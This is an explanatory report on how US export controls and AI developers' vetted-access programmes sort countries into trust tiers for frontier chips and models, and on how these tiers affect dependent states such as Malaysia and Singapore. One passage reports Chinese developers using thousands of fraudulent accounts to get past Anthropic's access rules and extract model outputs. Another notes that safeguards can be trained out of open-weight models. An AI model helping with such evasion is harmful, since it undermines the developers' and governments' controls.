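# Trust tiers for frontier AI access and their effect on the countries outside them

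## What frontier AI access means and who can withhold it

Access to frontier AI means being able to use the most capable AI models available at a given time, or to buy the chips used to build and run them. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near that top level, such as the best versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. Few companies make such models, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. These companies and their governments sort countries, organisations and individual users into classes called trust tiers, according to how much they trust them, and give each tier a different level of access.

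Trust tiers have become a matter of national security because frontier models can find flaws in software. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that the defenders of a country's banks, hospitals and power grids will increasingly need strong models to find flaws before attackers exploit them. They call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

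### Models, weights and remote services

A frontier AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it without needing anything more from the developer.

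Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves. A customer sends a request over the internet to a data centre, where the developer or a licensed cloud company runs the model and returns the answer. Because the customer has no copy of the model, every product they built on it stops working if the service stops.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. A copy on a ministry's own server keeps working whatever the developer or its government decides later. This also worries security officials, because users can train away the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

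Frontier AI needs computing power for training and for inference, and smaller countries can more realistically afford the second. Training happens before a model is released. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on the research group Epoch AI, report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time somebody uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for inference, enough for sensitive government work and critical services, would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would give a country inference sovereignty, meaning the ability to run capable models on infrastructure under national control, whoever trained them, but not the ability to train the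 next model.

### How export control works

The American government withholds chips and models mainly through export control, which requires sellers to get a government licence before supplying certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an export needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, according to BIS's introductory brochure. Sensitive items have a classification number on the Commerce Control List. Many everyday goods fall under the regulations without appearing on the list, and most of those need no licence.

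BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group A includes close partners of the United States, while Group D covers countries that raise particular concerns. Subgroup D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country's group helps determine which exceptions a seller can use and how sceptically officials read an application.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, letting the person inspect something that reveals the technology counts as a release, and so does a conversation about it. If a chip company in California shows controlled design files to an Indian engineer on its staff, it needs whatever licence it would have needed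 to send them to India. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer executes, so it restricts learning how a technology works much more than using it.

Ordinary licence requirements appear in public rules, but BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that particular exports now need a licence. The letter sets out which items or activities it covers and how BIS will treat applications, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial (Venable, 2024). A company that goes ahead without a licence breaks the EAR, and the law firm Steptoe notes that BIS treats this like a breach of any other licence requirement.

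Such a letter can cover items that were not controlled the day before. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its October rule on chip exports to China, and that a lawyer complained that the items in these letters do not appear on the control list. The letters appeal to the government because they are fast, but a foreign customer may have no rule to read until the service stops. This happened in June 2026, when a letter to Anthropic covering all foreign nationals led the company to switch off two models worldwide.

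### Four gates

A would-be user can meet a refusal at four points.

| Gate | Who decides | On what criterion | What the outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | BIS, by public rule or is-informed letter | The chip's computing power, the destination, the buyer and the intended use | Hardware for training or running any model at home |
| Weights | The developer, by publishing them or not; BIS, where a rule covers them | The developer's commercial and safety judgment; in BIS's 2025 rule, closed weights and a threshold of training computation | A copy to run and adapt independently |
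| Use of a running model | The Commerce Department, by an order to the developer | The user's nationality, with exceptions for approved partners | All use of the model, including through cloud companies that resell it |
| A company's own terms | The developer | Location, identity, profession, and whatever vetting the company chooses | The strongest model, or a version with fewer safeguards |

American chip rules measure computing power as total processing performance (TPP), a single figure that officials use to set thresholds and caps. The chip gate has the widest effect of the four gates because it also limits the use of open-weight models, since a university can download the weights for free but may have no chips to run them on.

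A developer can withhold a model's weights for years but cannot recall them once they are published. Governments have regulated the weights gate less than the others. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

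An order against a running model is the quickest to impose and the easiest to reverse, because the developer only has to change who can log in. It also affects customers who buy access through another company. When Anthropic's models became unavailable, firms that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier.

The company's own terms can limit access even when no government has intervened. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, is a vetted-partner programme, which gives selected organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds reasonable arguments for arrangements like this. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those excluded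 can do about it.

China, like the United States, has export controls, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it could restrict future Chinese models, including the open-weight ones that other countries now treat as insurance against losing access to American models.

### Why two countries can hold the gates

None of this would work if the means of making and running frontier models were spread around the world. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), places 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the figure, which CNAS took from a count by Epoch AI. Epoch found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that do most AI work) and China had 15%.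 Its dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the 90% is a share of a sample, though probably a fairly representative one.

A newer count gives the United States and China a lower combined share, about 82%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs and production records that Epoch AI turned into a public database in October 2026. The lower figure doesn't show that concentration is easing, because the earlier count covered only the clusters that researchers could find at a single date, while the newer one follows several years of chips to their destinations.

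Smuggling makes China's share even more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. Four-fifths is probably the safer figure, which leaves some 190 countries sharing the remaining fifth.

The location of data centres also understates the American position. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies run data centres in many countries and are subject to American law in all of them. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*, so an order or a commercial decision aimed at a cloud company can also affect developers and their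 customers.

The producer states themselves depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States can still restrict where many of those chips go, because its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover some foreign-made goods that rely on American tools or designs.

### Hubs and chokepoints

The standard account of how concentration turns into power over other countries is Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), which predates the current AI boom. In networks of banks, companies or computers, newcomers tend to join where many others already are, because a payment system, for example, is more useful the more banks belong to it. Over time a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, not statecraft, but each hub falls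 under some government's jurisdiction. That government can collect the information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) and limit or penalise other people's use of it (the chokepoint effect).

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers. American agencies used its data after the September 11 attacks to find out who was funding terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe forced SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, according to Lawfare.

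In Farrell and Newman's account, a government needs both jurisdiction and domestic institutions that let it give the order. The United States of 2019 could oblige its internet companies to hand over information (the "panopticon"), but it had no legal means of making them cut a whole country out of the network (the "chokepoint"). For AI, export law seems to provide those means. BIS already had the power to write to a single company, and in June 2026 it extended this power to a service running in American data centres, although foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export before.

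Woodward and Rogoyski think that frontier AI fits Farrell and Newman's theory, with a few products and the clouds that serve them taking the place of a network. But the fit is imperfect, because a company can switch models without anyone's agreement once it has had time to rebuild its software, whereas a bank that wants to leave SWIFT must persuade other banks to leave with it. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure, and downloadable models have much in common with those markets.

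The power gained by controlling access to frontier models depends on how much better they are than freely available ones. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls this gap the frontier premium. A country that loses access can switch to a freely available model with little disruption if the premium is small, but has no comparable alternative if it is large.

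This raises two questions for the dependent states. The first is who is excluded and what they lose. The second is whether the restrictions reduce the risk that justifies them or mainly push people towards alternatives that nobody can restrict. A Lawfare article observes that if the safeguards failed on a model with strong hacking ability, a hostile actor could gain real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. The same article calls the chip controls a cautionary tale, since China narrowed the gap while they were in force and may have moved faster because of them. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) raised a similar worry about the June cut-off, that foreign governments and companies would conclude they should not build on American AI. If they went to open-weight models instead, Washington would lose its say over how they use AI, and they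 could remove the safeguards.

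## Country tiers for AI chips, from the 2025 Diffusion Rule to the November 2026 rule

Before 2025, US chip controls covered only part of the world. BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended the licence requirement to more countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they bought the chips. Other countries could buy chips without limit. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have ended that for all but 18 of them, but BIS never enforced it. Under its replacement, in force since 19 November 2026, the nationality of the company that owns or rents a chip often matters more than the country where the chip is located.

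### The Diffusion Rule's three groups

The Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required sellers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country. Its exceptions and review policies divided countries into three groups.

The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these countries could keep buying AI chips for use there without a cap. BIS would normally refuse exports to Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of subgroup D:5. The other countries, roughly 150, were in a middle group with capped purchases. This group included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

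BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing a cap by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

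| Route for a buyer in the middle group | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, exempt from licensing | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, drawn from a country allocation | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Approved operator from the middle group | About 5 billion TPP per company per country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Approved operator from the US or an allied country | No fixed number, but at most 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-group country | Depends on the company |

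Purchases under the small-order exception, which was for buyers like universities and hospitals, did not count against the national allocation. For larger orders, BIS would generally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, then refuse them. A government could double the allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

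Data-centre operators approved as "validated end users" were exempt from the national cap. BIS had created this status for data centres in 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two. An operator from the United States or an allied country could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and an American operator had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator from the middle group needed a separate approval for each country. Both kinds of operator had to meet security requirements for their buildings, staff, networks and supply chains.

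These caps were generous for most countries and tight for a few. The ordinary three-year allocation for a country in the middle group was half the size of the cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened in Memphis in 2024. Few of these countries had plans on that scale. For those that did, such as the UAE, the cap made approved operators the only realistic way to get enough chips, and the largest operators were American.

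The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS did not control published weights or those of any closed model less powerful than the best published one, since controlling a model weaker than a free download would achieve nothing. Companies from the allied group could still hold controlled weights, but other foreign applicants faced a presumption of denial. BIS argued that weights needed protection because the rest of a model is often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, which means a thief who has the weights avoids the expense of training.

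### Why the Trump administration dropped it

BIS justified the rule by arguing that every advanced chip or model sent abroad adds some risk that an embargoed country will get it through theft or diversion, even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. But BIS also wanted foreign companies to have chips, because they might find good uses for AI that American firms would miss, and it accepted that American developers would need data centres abroad to serve their customers. The rule was supposed to satisfy both aims by keeping the largest training clusters in low-risk countries and letting other countries build smaller ones under conditions.

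The caps also gave middle-group governments that wanted more chips a reason to tighten their own export controls, and operators that wanted approval a reason to remove Chinese equipment. This leverage is probably the best argument for the rule, because similar pressure had already worked once. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close links to the Emirati state, needed American licences for its chips and agreed to phase out Chinese hardware. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

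Countries in the middle group saw the rule as a demotion. Ten members of the European Union were on the allied list and 17 were not, so a French company could buy chips freely while a Polish one had to share a national cap, even though both countries belong to the EU's single market. The European Commission publicly objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk.

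Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the Diffusion Rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle and Microsoft, which rent out chips in many countries, made similar complaints. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that capped countries would turn to China for their AI infrastructure. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their argument, though it may still be correct.

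The argument looked better a week after BIS announced the rule, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that was close in ability to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights did not cover R1, because it was neither American nor closed. A country short of American chips could run R1 on whatever hardware it had, and its engineers would then build their products around a Chinese model.

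The claim about Chinese chips was weaker. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most of them would stay in China. A capped country that wanted a large cluster in 2025 would have struggled to find a Chinese supplier. The short-run danger was therefore that countries would adopt Chinese models, often on American chips, and the caps did little to encourage or prevent that.

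BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the decision came against a background of protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Because the rule was never enforced, there is no evidence on whether the caps would have won concessions or sent buyers to China.

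The announcement did not repeal the regulations themselves. This caused trouble because the Diffusion Rule had moved some older controls to new places in the regulations, including the 2023 licence requirement for companies with headquarters or a parent company in an embargoed country. BIS later had to publish guidance saying that this requirement still applied even when the buyer was in another country, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Morrison Foerster describes general uncertainty about which parts of the old framework were still valid.

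### Deals with single countries

The Trump administration took 18 months to produce its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. Meanwhile, it negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time. They had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so the administration could bargain with licence approvals.

The UAE's agreement came first, during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It centred on a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and where American companies would run much of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. In exchange, the UAE committed to invest in American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its national security rules with those of the United States, including protections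 against diverting American technology. During the same trip, Saudi Arabia announced large purchases from Nvidia and AMD through Humain, its new state-backed AI company, as part of a wider programme of national AI spending.

Licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Humain's chief executive had promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and the Saudi government had raised its pledge of investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion. A GB300 counts for more than two H100s by TPP, so each company's authorisation exceeded the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-group country over three years.

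The conditions in these deals overlap with those of the Diffusion Rule, especially on security, reporting and Chinese equipment. The deals added investment in the United States as a condition, which has no obvious connection to preventing chip smuggling. They also had no published formula, so while Portugal or Kenya could have looked up its allocation under the Diffusion Rule, neither could look up what it would have to offer for terms like the UAE's. Few countries could have afforded those terms.

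The American AI Exports Program was meant to reach more widely. In a July 2025 executive order on exporting the American "technology stack", Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create it. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers, with chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name the target countries and the federal help the companies want. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomacy.

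The programme responds to the complaint that the United States was leaving the market to China, but the companies still have to follow export controls, including licensing. One part of the American government might therefore finance a customer's data centre while another decides whether the chips can be shipped. A complete package also has a drawback for buyers worried about dependence, since the hardware, cloud and model would all come from companies under American law.

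Policy towards China loosened in the same period. In a rule published in January 2026, BIS (2026) ended its presumption of denial for some chips going to China and Macau, provided that exporters met certain conditions. Each sale still needed a licence. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and BIS had spent years trying to keep chips of roughly that class out of China.

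### The rule of November 2026

A scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia pushed policy the other way. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the new rule came out days later.

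The rule appeared at an awkward time for diplomacy, on 16 November, just as Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, Reuters in the Straits Times, 2026). The same report says the Commerce Department was under pressure after accounts that it had ignored smuggling. The department may not have had much say in the rule, because BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says other agencies had never written a BIS rule before.

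#### Renting chips from abroad

A company in Beijing can use advanced chips without smuggling them into China, by renting access over the internet to chips legally imported into a Malaysian data centre. American law did little to restrict such rentals because BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even if shipping them to that customer required a licence.

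BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by controlling chips according to their use. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Companies based elsewhere also count if their ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts on shopping and social media sites, are exempt.

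The control also applies after a chip is delivered. If a Thai operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips, including someone who had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

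Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of these older arrangements contestable. The operators have a fair point, since many of them could have concluded from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting was allowed. But BIS can put pressure on them without settling that question, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips falls behind quickly.

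#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, or a little over four of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. It is less than half of what a single buyer could have imported every year under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception.

The threshold of 760 H100s is less than 1% of the 100,000 in xAI's Memphis training cluster when it opened in 2024, and developers have built much larger clusters since. Running at their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began.

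A cluster below the threshold would still be enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. The run would have taken about five months on 760 of them, though that excludes the earlier experiments, and V3 is a 2024 model. A Chinese company could train a smaller model on rented chips abroad, adapt an existing one, or run a finished one for a moderate number of customers, but it could not come close to training a frontier model.

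It might try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A developer needs fast links between chips to use them in one large training run, so sites without such links would be of limited use for frontier training. They would still work well for running models, which splits easily into separate jobs. Morrison Foerster recommends that industry comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

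#### Five countries and an American exception

The rule also requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It restores the earlier requirements for the Gulf states and other countries covered before the Diffusion Rule. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to impose the changes without prior notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

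Chips can go to a buyer in one of the five countries without the new licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or has an American parent company, as long as the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan. So Microsoft or Amazon can fill a data centre with chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company building next door has to apply to Washington. The Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power American operators could build in Malaysia, and would have let Japanese and German operators seek the same approval as American ones.

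There is a security argument for exempting American companies, because BIS can inspect and punish them more easily and they have a great deal to lose. Their exemption also covers only the licence for the five countries. An American cloud company that wants to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer from Johor still needs permission, because the data-centre control applies everywhere. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, however carefully those competitors check their customers. A Malaysian operator can't earn the exemption by good behaviour and can only apply for licences.

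The rule affects local chip designers as well. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise, and BIS now accepts fewer ways of showing this when the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

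#### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and classification 4E091, which covered model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts survived, a licence exception connected with manufacturing chips and the worldwide reach of BIS's rule on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Without that reach, much of the new regime would be hard to apply to chips made in Taiwan.

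With 4E091 gone, no general American rule restricts where a company may store the weights of its best closed model, although BIS has begun to use licences to control who can use particular finished models. It is odd that the control on weights disappeared while the controls on chips got stricter, since weights are easier to steal. The practical effect may be small, because developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

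### How the five governments reacted

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly defied the rule or welcomed it without reservation, though Thailand came closest to welcoming it. Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared and did not want to be a hub for passing American goods on to China. She promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effect on investment. Earlier in the year, Indonesian police had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. Officials found server racks without the chips that should have been inside.

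Brazil's position is harder to describe because most reporting on the rule, like the Megaspeed affair itself, concerned the other four countries, all in Southeast Asia. No prominent public response from the Brazilian government had emerged by early December.

Singapore wanted to protect its reputation because Megaspeed has its headquarters there. Two ministries said in a joint statement that the country did not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that the ministries also said they were discussing with American officials how to provide "trusted access" for Singapore companies. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on such arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore is in effect asking for a higher tier, and if it gets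 one, the new system will have gained its first bilateral exception within weeks.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit. Chinese firms were going to pay a good part of the rent, and Mustaffa reports that projects which depend on their demand are now at risk. Lenders and investors have begun to reassess these projects.

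Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, responded on 18 November that operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The second question is reasonable because many Malaysian data centres rent capacity to third parties. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

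It was also looking into whether companies had illegally re-exported chips from Malaysia. A week later, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that officials were preparing a separate warning to data centre operators about firms on American blacklists. The New York Times had reported that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

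Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating, saying on 1 December that Malaysia accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). It is unclear what this can mean in practice. The rule mostly leaves American firms alone, and the licence requirement for everyone else comes from American law, which binds anybody who handles the chips. Malaysia can decline to enforce it, but operators would still risk losing their supply of chips, and BIS has reserved the right to punish countries that ignore violations.

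## How AI companies choose who gets their strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who can use their models under their own terms of service, whatever export law allows. A Singapore company with all the licensed chips it wants still needs permission from the developer whose model it wants to use. Both developers sell their ordinary public models only in countries on their supported lists, and offer stronger or less restricted models only through vetted-partner programmes.

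### Country and ownership rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services. Most dependent states are on both lists, including Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither. American sanctions would block most sales to Iran and North Korea anyway, but leaving out China was largely the companies' own choice, since remote use of American software did not generally count as an export.

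Chinese groups could get around a list of supported countries by buying through a subsidiary in one of them. In September 2025 Anthropic tried to stop this by refusing any company controlled by an unsupported country, wherever it operates. The rule covers firms in which companies from such a country hold more than half the shares, directly or through intermediaries. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing technology group therefore cannot buy Claude, while a locally owned competitor can. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had applied a similar headquarters test to chip buyers since 2023. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can oblige such subsidiaries to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the subsidiaries could use Claude for military work or to train rival models.

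These rules are hard to enforce. A developer can check where a connection comes from, the customer's phone number and payment card, and who owns a business account, but resellers can hide most of this. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to improve their own models. The country rules probably work much better against ordinary Chinese businesses, which need contracts and invoices, than against Chinese AI developers, the customers Anthropic most wants to keep out.

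Selling through other companies' platforms makes customers even harder to check. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned that when a customer comes through a third party, it may know less about who is making a request and why, and that it might therefore limit access to its most permissive models.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected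 others to have models with the same abilities soon, so it gave this one first to organisations that could fix the flaws.

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

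Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying the company for access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more members, based in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic and that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

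Anthropic's offer of Mythos access to 150 more organisations brought the total to about 200, and the company declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. ENISA's access has been a matter of dispute.

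Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a partial list of countries from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India and Switzerland were among the 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule. No African, Latin American, Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian country appears on the list, but it is incomplete, and Anthropic said that most of the new members provide infrastructure to many other countries.

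A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic explained at the launch that both were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had its safeguards lifted in some areas, while Fable 5 passed certain high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In April members had a stronger model than any ordinary customer could buy, but from June the main difference was which requests the safeguards blocked.

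The same is true of the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Being outside the vetted programme makes very little difference to a business that wants help with coding or office work, but it may matter a lot to a security team that needs to prove a flaw is exploitable.

### How an applicant gets in

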